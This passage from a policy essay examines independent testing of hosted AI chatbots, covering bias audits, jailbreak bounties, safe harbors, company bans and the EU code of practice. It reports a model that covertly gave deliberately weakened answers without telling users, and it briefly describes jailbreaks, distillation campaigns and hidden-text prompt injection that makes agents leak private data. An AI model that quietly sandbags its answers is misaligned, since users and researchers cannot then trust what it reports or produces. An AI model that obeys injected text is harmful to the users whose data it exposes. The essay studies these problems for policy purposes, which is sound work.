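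AI agents make this objection stronger. They can write the test prompts, translate them, run them and sort through the alarms, so a company could cover hundreds of languages without hiring speakers of each. The main doubt is how well they can grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages, in which government institutes took part. It concludes that AI graders are promising but still need human oversight, especially when an answer is only subtly harmful. Two AI graders used by Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed on 11.5 percent of one set of free-text medical answers.

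Graders will improve, and some of the disagreement was about the medicine, not about what the answers said. A physician who rechecked a set of hard cases agreed with at least one grader about what each answer recommended, but often disagreed with the official answer. A bias shared by the models would be harder to fix. If nine models all recommend mental health assessments for unhoused patients too often, a tenth model used as a grader may well fail to flag the error.

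Agents help outside researchers too. A graduate student with a good agent could run a test that once needed a team of ten, so getting the company's permission would be one of her largest remaining obstacles. Her automated requests may also look more suspicious to the company than a few questions typed by hand.

### Can downloadable models stand in for hosted ones?

Some research is about open-weight models themselves. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models on recruiting tasks. When a job advertisement stressed traits such as assertiveness, the models gave women lower scores. Employers use such models, so the result is useful to them whether or not it applies to ChatGPT.

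Downloadable models can mislead in either direction when they stand in for hosted ones. A researcher who used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the language gap in GPT-5.6 Luna would have expected about 44 points instead of two. A researcher who used it to study GPT-5.4 mini would have expected a racial gap that Gao and colleagues didn't find. *LoWAgent* (2026), which measures how well models complete tasks on websites, also found that downloadable models lost much more ability than hosted ones in less-used languages. Larger downloadable models may be better substitutes, but a researcher would have to test the hosted model to know.

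Some flaws are in the product rather than the model. For example, nobody could have found the failure of the hotline banner in OpenAI's ChatGPT Health by downloading a set of weights.

### Will users report the problems?

Users notice some flaws, especially obvious ones such as insults and made-up facts, and a product with a billion users gets many complaints. If people in the earlier example complained about 1 percent of their conversations, the company would receive 80 million complaints a week. Even if everyone who got the dangerous advice complained, the company would have to find those 8,000 reports among the 80 million, or one in 10,000.

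Most affected users probably wouldn't complain. A man with asthma who reads that he can wait a day has no way to know he should be in an emergency department. Someone in a suicidal crisis won't report a banner that never appeared. A person who wanted help with a crime, and got it, has good reason to keep quiet.

Other people can't notice for them, either. Longpre and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answers are private, unlike public posts on social media. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection. To notice bias, she would need to know what the software decided about an identical applicant with a different name, which Study A sets out to measure.

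## The case for control, and how to recognize good faith

Companies have reasons to limit outside testing even when it would find flaws they missed. Those reasons are much stronger for tests involving biological weapons than for Study A, the résumé comparison.

### Why companies want control

A researcher and a criminal can send the same request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of abuse, concludes that in advanced biology "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and even the person asking may not know which. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

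If a company let anyone jailbreak its model for research, criminals would say they were researchers. Some of the people Anthropic caught had already used cover stories. A user in China who was working on an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defense manufacturer. A hacker who stole companies' data and extorted them also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. So a history of useful reports doesn't prove that someone is acting in good faith.

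Some answers are dangerous no matter who asks for them, because even a careful researcher can lose a laptop or put too much detail in an appendix. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, then its most powerful public model. Anthropic believed the model could give a would-be weapons maker abilities he couldn't find anywhere else. It knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, whose questions went to a weaker model instead. In August it narrowed the rules, which sent about 85 percent fewer questions to the weaker model in its tests, but it still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

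Companies also worry about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Those initial requests would have looked a lot like a test of Claude's safeguards.

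The number of requests from an account doesn't reliably separate copiers from auditors. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account on average. Study A would send 2,000 requests from one account. In a single day, the campaign was about 1,500 times the size of the whole study, but Anthropic had to link the accounts to see that.

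Developers have to protect their other customers too. Distillers often use stolen API keys, so their traffic runs through a legitimate customer's account. A tester who checks whether a chatbot leaks personal information may obtain real people's details. Heavy automated traffic could also slow the service for everyone, though few academic studies would generate that much.

Judging every user's purpose individually would take an enormous amount of work. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken about 1,900 people working full time for those six months. But most of the banned users presumably weren't researchers. If one in 1,000 had appealed on the grounds of doing research, two reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each appeal. Hard cases would take longer,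 and more people would make false claims if those claims worked, but a large company could afford many more than two reviewers.

### The September bans

Anthropic's misuse report, published on September 10, 2026, included five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have helped someone develop a biological weapon. One case concerned a grant application for research at a military institute on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The others involved bird flu, poxviruses, venoms and toxins.

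Anthropic called these people "working scientists" and didn't claim that they meant any harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it didn't know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists. The National (2026) also noted the lack of detail about institutional affiliation.

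Anthropic didn't have to establish anyone's intentions to justify the bans, because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. But after Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life scientists, the platform's operator regained access within days. Bans may therefore deter cautious, honest researchers more than determined evaders.

The classifiers had mixed results. They limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated provided mainly clerical help. But Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the venom and toxin work continued mostly without interference. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

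This is good evidence for restricting advanced biology but much weaker evidence for restricting safeguard tests, because none of the five cases involved someone testing Claude itself.

### The June shutdown

The June episode began with a report from Amazon, a business partner and major investor in Anthropic. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to provide restricted information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon contacted the Trump administration on June 11, and at least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

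On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously.

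Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a source familiar with Anthropic, the company had received no warning before officials set a 90-minute deadline.

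Some observers suspected that the June order was political retaliation. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026).

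The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce Fable 5's most worrying result. That supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but it doesn't show what officials believed on June 12, when they were hearing from several companies and had little time. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests.

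The episode gives companies a new reason to want control over testing. One tester's report led to a product being withdrawn for more than two weeks, so a developer will want to hear about the next jailbreak before the government does. But rules against independent testing wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, since the tester was already a trusted partner. An agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have helped more, because the two sides disagreed about how serious this one was.

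### When control protects the company's lead

Developers can also use safeguards against competitors, and those safeguards can interfere with research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologized the next day and agreed to make the limits visible.

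A hidden limit can damage a study more than a refusal does, because a researcher can count refusals but may record a weakened answer as the best the model can do.

The company also has a conflict of interest when it decides which research is legitimate. A manager may sincerely believe that a critic is reckless, but he also has a reason to want that to be true.

### Judging the person or the conduct

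A company can judge a researcher's good faith by checking who she is before the test or by reviewing what she did after it. Verification programs take the first approach. When users wanted models without certain safeguards, Anthropic examined whether their organizations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information.

Checking people beforehand can prevent harm, which matters most when a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. But knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what she plans to do. A credible institution backed the bird flu researcher's work, but that didn't resolve Anthropic's concerns. Institutional checks can also make harmless work look suspicious. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

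The security field relies more on conduct to judge good faith. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's policy on hacking charges. HackerOne also excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask about borderline plans before they start. If a company and a researcher disagree about whether the work was in good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research.

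For AI research, a company could ask three questions about conduct:

- **Scope:** Did the researcher ask only for what the study needed? In Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, a sentence or two is often enough to show whether the chatbot refused, so the researchers could cap the length of the answers.
- **Data handling:** Did she keep dangerous answers and personal information secure, and delete what she no longer needed?
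- **Disclosure:** Did she give the company a chance to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing enough for others to exploit it?

This approach is open to people without credentials, but it may come too late to prevent harm. It also requires a record of what happened. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which gives them less privacy. A researcher can help by filing a dated plan with a university or a public registry before sending her first request. The plan wouldn't prove that she was honest, but it would be better evidence than an explanation written after a ban.

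### Four difficult cases

Each approach leads to different mistakes. In the examples below, the student, the journalist and the rival's employee are doing legitimate research, while the hobbyist is careless.

| Tester | Risk of judging the person beforehand | Risk of judging the conduct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| An unaffiliated student runs Study B and reports the failures privately | The company rejects her because no institution will vouch for her | An automatic ban ends the study before anyone looks at her conduct |
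| A journalist poses as a suicidal teenager to test a chatbot, then gives the company two days to comment | The company can easily verify her job but refuses because it expects a bad story | The company treats the false identity and short notice as bad faith |
| A rival developer's employee runs Study A | The company rejects a sound audit because of who employs him | The company approves the audit but can't see whether his employer later trains a model on the answers |
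| A hobbyist posts a working jailbreak for weapons information the night he finds it | A check on credentials doesn't stop him, because he never applies | The company recognizes the mistake only after the jailbreak has spread |

The journalist's false identity deceives only a chatbot, and her article needn't teach anyone to cause harm. Two days may be enough notice if children are getting bad advice now. A rule requiring several months of silence would protect the company more than its users.

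An auditor who works for a rival company is hard to judge because his employer could also use the model's answers for training. Excluding him would mean losing a tester who may know where to look for problems. A better solution would be a contract that lets him publish the audit, bars his employer from training on the answers, and caps how many he can collect.

The hobbyist acted badly because he published a jailbreak that readers could use to hurt people. If he had instead found sound evidence that a chatbot suggested lower salaries for women, publishing it the same night would have been reasonable. A ban might stop him from testing again, but it wouldn't remove the jailbreak from the internet.

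### Why security standards fit bias audits poorly

IBM's definition, like the Justice Department's, covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities, so Study A doesn't fit it easily. OpenAI also invites reports of bugs, which could include bias, but it does so as part of a security program. HackerOne's January 2026 framework for AI research is broader. CyberScoop described it as covering AI safety and work on unintended outputs "that can impact security outcomes". It may not cover a biased salary estimate, which can be unfair without affecting anyone's security.

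Adding the word "bias" to these definitions wouldn't be enough, because a bias audit relies on hundreds of comparisons rather than one successful break-in. An employee who expects a short demonstration might dismiss a good bias report or mistake the repeated requests for abuse.

Secrecy also does less to protect people when the flaw is bias. Waiting to publish a security hole keeps it from attackers while the company fixes it, but attackers have little use for the news that a chatbot favors some job applicants over others. A delay leaves the applicants the chatbot disfavors exposed to the bias without knowing it, and employers may keep using the product. An auditor might still share her results with the company before publishing so it can correct errors, but publishing promptly shouldn't count as evidence of bad faith.

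IBM requires research to be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals, the public, and IBM". A security researcher can usually meet this condition by leaving the company's systems intact, but a bias auditor who does so can still damage the company's reputation by publishing accurate results. IBM may not have meant to include reputational harm of this kind, but a standard for bias audits should explicitly exclude it.

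The same problem could arise when companies decide which reports to handle first. After the June shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much new ability they give the user, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. These criteria make sense for hacking jailbreaks, but bias doesn't give an attacker any new ability, so a severe case could score close to zero. A scale for bias would instead measure how many people the flaw affects, how much they lose, and whether they can notice or appeal the decision.

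An auditor testing for bias in good faith should use enough cases to support her conclusion, publish her results whether or not they show bias, and avoid using real people's data without a good reason. Sending invented applications to a chatbot is fine, but sending them to a working recruiter wastes his time and needs a stronger justification.

### How much control each kind of test needs

A company that opens testing to everyone will sometimes let in a malicious user, and one that closes it will lose honest studies. Let p be the share of would-be testers who are malicious, B the value of an honest study, and H the extra harm a malicious user could do because of the permission. Ignoring other costs, the company should allow the test if

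(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose one tester in 100 is malicious and an honest study is worth $200,000 to the public. For each malicious tester, there are 99 honest studies worth a total of $19.8 million, so the company should allow the test if the extra harm from each malicious tester would average less than that. Someone who abused permission to run Study A could do almost no harm, so the company should clearly allow it. Someone who got expert help with a pandemic virus could cause far more than $19.8 million in damage, so a strict identity check would make sense even if it turned away many honest scientists.

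H includes only the harm that granting permission adds. If a malicious user could get the same answer from a library or a weaker public model, blocking a researcher prevents little harm. By Anthropic's own account, this was true of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

Most of the case for control doesn't apply to bias audits. An auditor doesn't usually ask for dangerous information, and a criminal would gain nothing by posing as an auditor. The company still has a legitimate interest in preventing distillation, protecting personal data and limiting traffic. It could address most of those concerns by capping requests and barring auditors from training competing models on the answers. Study A would fit easily within a modest cap.

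Ordinary harm testing falls in between. It includes checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, fails to direct a suicidal user to help, or insults people in some languages. The company can't be sure who is asking, but many of the answers would add little to what people can already find. Rules on scope, data handling and disclosure are usually enough, and the company can review unusual cases afterward. Study B could use such requests to compare refusals across languages without asking for detailed help with a weapon.

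Prior checks make the most sense for advanced biology, the most powerful hacking abilities, and other subjects where a single answer could contribute to mass harm. Some bias audits cross into these areas. A researcher might want to know whether a model is more likely to help with a virus if the user has an American name rather than an Iranian one. Her question is about bias, but she would need the same permission as anyone else asking for that help.

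## Safe harbors, disclosure systems and laws

Most tests don't need the strict checks that suit advanced biology, but a researcher who runs one can still lose her account or face legal threats from the company. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects her from both if she follows certain rules. Other remedies give her a way to report what she finds, or require the company to give an outsider access. The risk of a ban or lawsuit and the price of legal advice can stop a study, and uncertainty about the rules makes these obstacles look larger. Most remedies reduce at least one of them, but a few reduce none.

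### The legal safe harbor

The open letter of March 2024 asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments, and Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for both. Under the first, the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company gives up any claim under section 1201 of copyright law, treats the research as authorized under the main US hacking law (the CFAA), and waives the parts of its own terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

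The promise would cover tests for any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. Study A, the résumé comparison, and Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, would both qualify. In return, the researcher takes on duties borrowed from computer security. She must test only the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data. She must also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This delay would be a small burden for Study B but a serious one for Study A, because the bias would go on affecting job applicants in the meantime.

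Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power in their security policies. Under the proposal, a researcher accused of bad faith could defend her conduct in court. Because the protection depends on what she did, an unaffiliated student would have the same claim to it as a professor.

A company can waive only its own civil claims. It cannot authorize a crime, and in certain countries some outputs, particularly from image and video generators, are illegal to produce even in a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, protect the testers.

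### The technical safe harbor

A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. Under the second commitment, the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company, and to restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

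Telling researchers from criminals is the hard part, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do it. The first is to let independent bodies, such as universities and nonprofits, approve researchers in advance. Each body would get its own API keys, give access to people it trusted, and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government pilot that shares computing and data with researchers, could help choose the bodies. As a precedent, the University of Michigan served as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

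This would take the decision away from employees who might dislike a critic. But a university that has to answer for misuse also has reason to be cautious. Its lawyers might approve Study A in a day and delay Study B for a semester. The company could also choose only a few friendly institutions, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

The other way is to review suspensions afterward. Their sketch of an appeals process, which also asks researchers to register their plans, would work roughly like this for Study B:

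1. Before testing, the researchers file a form with their names, institution, API key, aims and timetable, and list the forbidden topics they will raise.
2. If the company's software flags their account, an employee looks for the form. If there isn't one, the company may suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, the employee checks that the institution is a recognized one, that the forbidden requests match the plan, and that the researchers haven't broken the disclosure rules.
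4. If the employee still has concerns, the company may suspend the account and explain why to the researchers' institution or supervisor.
5. The researchers may appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who uses published criteria and decides by a deadline, such as 30 days.

The third step excludes some of the people who most need protection. Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney kept closing, is one of the paper's 23 authors but is listed without an institution, so he would probably fail the test the paper proposes. A fairer version would let a nonprofit or professional association vouch for people like him.

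Bias auditors might fail to register for a different reason. The researcher in Study A asks for nothing forbidden, so she may not realize that she should register. If the software then wrongly flags her repeated requests as abuse, the company will have no registration form from her and may close her account. Companies should therefore let researchers register any study, and they shouldn't hold a missing registration against a researcher who appeals.

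### What the promises are worth to one student

The remedies can be compared using the earlier example of the student who valued her safeguard test at $8,000 and faced $10,000 in expected costs. Suppose a clear legal promise removes the risk of a lawsuit and cuts her lawyer's bill from $5,000 to $1,000. If the company remains the sole judge of good faith, the promise only halves the risk, and she still needs the full $5,000 of legal advice. Suppose also that a prompt appeal cuts the cost of a ban from $20,000 to $8,000, and that a technical safe harbor cuts the chance of a ban from 20 percent to 2 percent.

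| Protection | Ban | Lawsuit | Legal advice | Total | Student's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Stops |
| Legal promise, company judges good faith | $4,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $9,500 | Stops |
| Prompt appeal only | $1,600 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $7,600 | Goes ahead |
| Technical safe harbor only | $400 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,400 | Goes ahead |
| Clear legal promise only | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Goes ahead |
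| Clear legal promise and technical safe harbor | $400 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,400 | Goes ahead |

The clear legal promise saves her more than account protection does, but mostly by reducing her legal fees. For the many students who would never hire a lawyer, the legal promise is worth $1,000 and account protection $3,600. These numbers are invented, but the published cases also suggest that bans are the more common problem.

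### Proposals for Congress

Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for outside research. It wants policymakers to mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them voluntarily. Its version of the technical safe harbor would also protect "vetted researchers" from rate limits. That would help with large bias audits, but vetting again raises the question of who counts as a researcher.

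*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gave Congress two more specific proposals. One was to extend a safe harbor in a pending social media bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to research on generative AI. The other was to use the government's power as a customer to expand a bug bounty that Congress had already told the Defense Department to set up for the AI models it uses. That mandate covered only security holes. The memo's draft text would add "unsafe model behaviors" and require the department's contracts to allow participation in the bounty.

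A bounty of that kind would pay testers and give them permission, though only for models the department uses. The phrase "unsafe model behaviors" might not cover a biased salary estimate, so an auditor would want the law to mention discrimination.

According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Yet some responded to criticism. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some model safety research after reading a draft of the safe harbor paper, and Stanford HAI notes that Anthropic created a bounty for jailbreaks after the paper came out. These changes particularly helped people who test safeguards.

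### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI has separate bounties for security holes, for misuse and safety risks, and for biological dangers. In a July 2024 copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promises legal protection for "model issues research" conducted under the policy. But it also puts jailbreaks and other problems with the model's answers "strictly out of scope" and tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope. A lawyer could argue that the protection covers Study B even without a reward, but a student reading the page alone might well conclude that it doesn't.

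The rules also override OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict. That would help a researcher facing OpenAI's current ban on "unsolicited safety testing", if the 2024 wording still applies. OpenAI's general disclosure page contains no legal promise of its own and refers readers to the bounty program for details.

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security holes. It mainly covers problems with AI agents, such as hidden text on a website that makes a user's agent leak private information. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

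Bias isn't on the list, and the case-by-case rule suits it badly. The researcher in Study A could show that the chatbot recommends white applicants 4 percentage points more often, but she couldn't name a specific fix, because the cause might lie anywhere in the training. OpenAI requires agent attacks to produce the harmful behavior at least half the time. A similar requirement for bias would exclude almost any bias that shows up as a small difference between averages.

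The third bounty does reward jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary scheme into an ongoing private program that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole set of biological safety questions. Testers must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A tester with a 2 percent chance of success would earn $1,000 on average, so the prize alone wouldn't support many independent researchers.

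### What Anthropic offers now

Under a policy posted in May 2026, Anthropic's public bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and made-up facts. The company won't take legal action against people who look for security flaws under the policy and report them, if it decides "in our sole determination" that they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to remove this condition more than any other. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, which should reassure most security testers.

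The same policy invites people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks and other safety problems but doesn't promise to protect those who do. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could therefore be giving the company proof that she broke its usage policy. This may be an oversight, since Anthropic wants the reports. Adding one sentence that promises not to punish people for them would fix it.

Extending the security policy unchanged to all research wouldn't work, because its guidelines forbid testers from keeping the data they collect. The researchers in both studies have to keep the chatbot's answers so that others can check them. The policy also forbids tools that generate substantial traffic, which could hinder a large bias audit.

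Anthropic requires security testers to create accounts with a special email address and add an identifying label to their requests. It could use a similar label to send flagged research accounts to an employee before suspending them. Auditors who need to look like ordinary customers could instead register privately with an independent body and reveal themselves only if the company suspended them.

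Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* authorizes selected testers to look for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, and gives them free access. It pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The program should greatly reduce testers' fear of being banned. But most of a study's value to an academic may come from publishing it, and the company can refuse permission.

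| Program | Jailbreaks | Bias | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (2024 rules) | No reward | No reward for problems with answers | Yes, with unclear scope |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Excluded | Not listed | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Universal ones, by application | No | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic public bounty | Excluded | No | Yes, but Anthropic judges good faith |
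| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal ones, by application | No | Authorizes the testing |

None of these policies expressly promises to keep a good-faith researcher's account open.

### Other developers, and a bounty for bias

The other large developers' bounties also focus on security. When Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and objectionable answers and told people to report them through the products' feedback buttons. Microsoft has paid for reports of security weaknesses in Copilot, its AI assistant. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta's protection for Llama 2 research covered privacy and security problems, such as extracting the model's training data. SpaceXSI requires official permission, which leaves uninvited testers unprotected.

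Companies have a fair reason to keep most jailbreaks out of ordinary bounties. According to OpenAI's 2024 rules, problems with a model's answers often take substantial research to fix, unlike a single bug in a program. Paying for every rude answer would also bring in more reports than the staff could handle. But a company could refuse to pay for a jailbreak and still promise not to ban the person who found it.

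Twitter showed in 2021 that a bounty can help find bias. It published the code of a system that had cropped users' photographs and invited people to look for ways it could cause harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the system favored faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Because testers could run the code themselves, they didn't have to risk losing their accounts. A developer that won't publish its model would have to protect testers' accounts as well as offer a prize.

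### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne's framework comes closest to meeting the open letter's demands for legal protection. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report researchers for good-faith testing, exempts that testing from conflicting terms of service, and offers to help if someone else sues. The protection covers anyone looking for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The statement doesn't mention bias, but if a chatbot favored white applicants, that would presumably count as an unintended outcome.

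The rest of the definition is less helpful to bias auditors because it requires researchers to use their results mainly to promote the security or safety of the AI system or the people who use it. In Study A, the user is an employer, while the people harmed are job applicants who may never use the chatbot. An auditor could argue that fair treatment is part of a system's safety, but adding "or people affected by it" to the definition would make that argument unnecessary.

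Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Adopting the framework doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing. A company can authorize tests only of systems it owns or controls, so an employer that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't give permission on the developer's behalf.

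The exemption from the terms should prevent bans for violating them, but the statement doesn't mention accounts or provide an appeal. A researcher whose account was automatically suspended would still have to persuade someone to restore it.

It isn't clear how many AI developers have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor framework. When HackerOne (2026) launched it in January, it named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any company that had adopted the framework. Participating programs display a badge. In May, the AI safe harbor field in HackerOne's record for Anthropic's bounty was empty. That is weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted the framework, but Anthropic's own policy doesn't mention it either. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when Johnson asked for comment on the launch.

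In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a research exemption from section 1201, so researchers must rely on companies' promises for much of their protection. This makes the framework more important. Cohen wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that they still needed stronger legal protection after that decision.

### Shared reports of flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when to publish. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies lacked common rules for this. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a security hole in several companies' AI services to report it to each company separately. If Study B found the same gap in five chatbots, following that practice would mean sending five reports, perhaps through five different forms.

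A shared report format would let a researcher write one report for all the affected companies. It could begin with the product, the model version, the test dates and the exact inputs. A jailbreak report would add how often the method worked and how much harm it could do, with any dangerous details in a section that only the affected companies could read. A bias report would need the number of matched pairs, the size of the gap with its margin of error, and a description of the people affected. Both would state when the researcher planned to publish.

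A neutral organization could forward the report to every affected developer and record when each one replied. Klyman and colleagues suggested something similar, "a kind of help-line for AI systems". The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI, has also called for a disclosure system for harms caused by algorithms. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* argues for more robust flaw disclosure by outsiders, and HackerOne cites it among the recommendations behind its safe harbor.

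Shared reports mainly lower uncertainty. They would also save time and give a researcher dated evidence of good faith if a company later accused her of carelessness. But a report doesn't protect its sender, and an honest one could make her easier to ban if the form asks for her API key and the company hasn't promised not to suspend accounts.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a technical safe harbor than any US law does. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

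In the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access after release. The access covers the most capable version on the market, the model's written reasoning where available, and, for some evaluators, the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. They may not train on the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without permission.

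The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. "Technical" retaliation would naturally include closing an account. To keep the protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, significantly endanger the public, or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when a finding would make an attack easier.

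This addresses bans, lawsuits and much of the uncertainty, and free access also saves money. The publication limit is about half the 90 days common in computer security. But the developer still selects the evaluators, so a researcher it turns down can't claim access. The ban on retaliation also seems to cover only the chosen evaluators, not every user who runs a test. A developer also doesn't have to give access if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

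The code is better suited to Study B than to Study A. Under it, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Study B would fit if it tested whether a model helps with such weapons. Developers must also consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination. But an auditor can't insist on access for Study A if the developer decides that biased hiring advice isn't a systemic risk.

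### Data from very large platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger claim to access, but it covers company data, not testing. It applies to search engines and online platforms that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply for internal data to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request, for example to protect trade secrets, but it doesn't choose the researchers.

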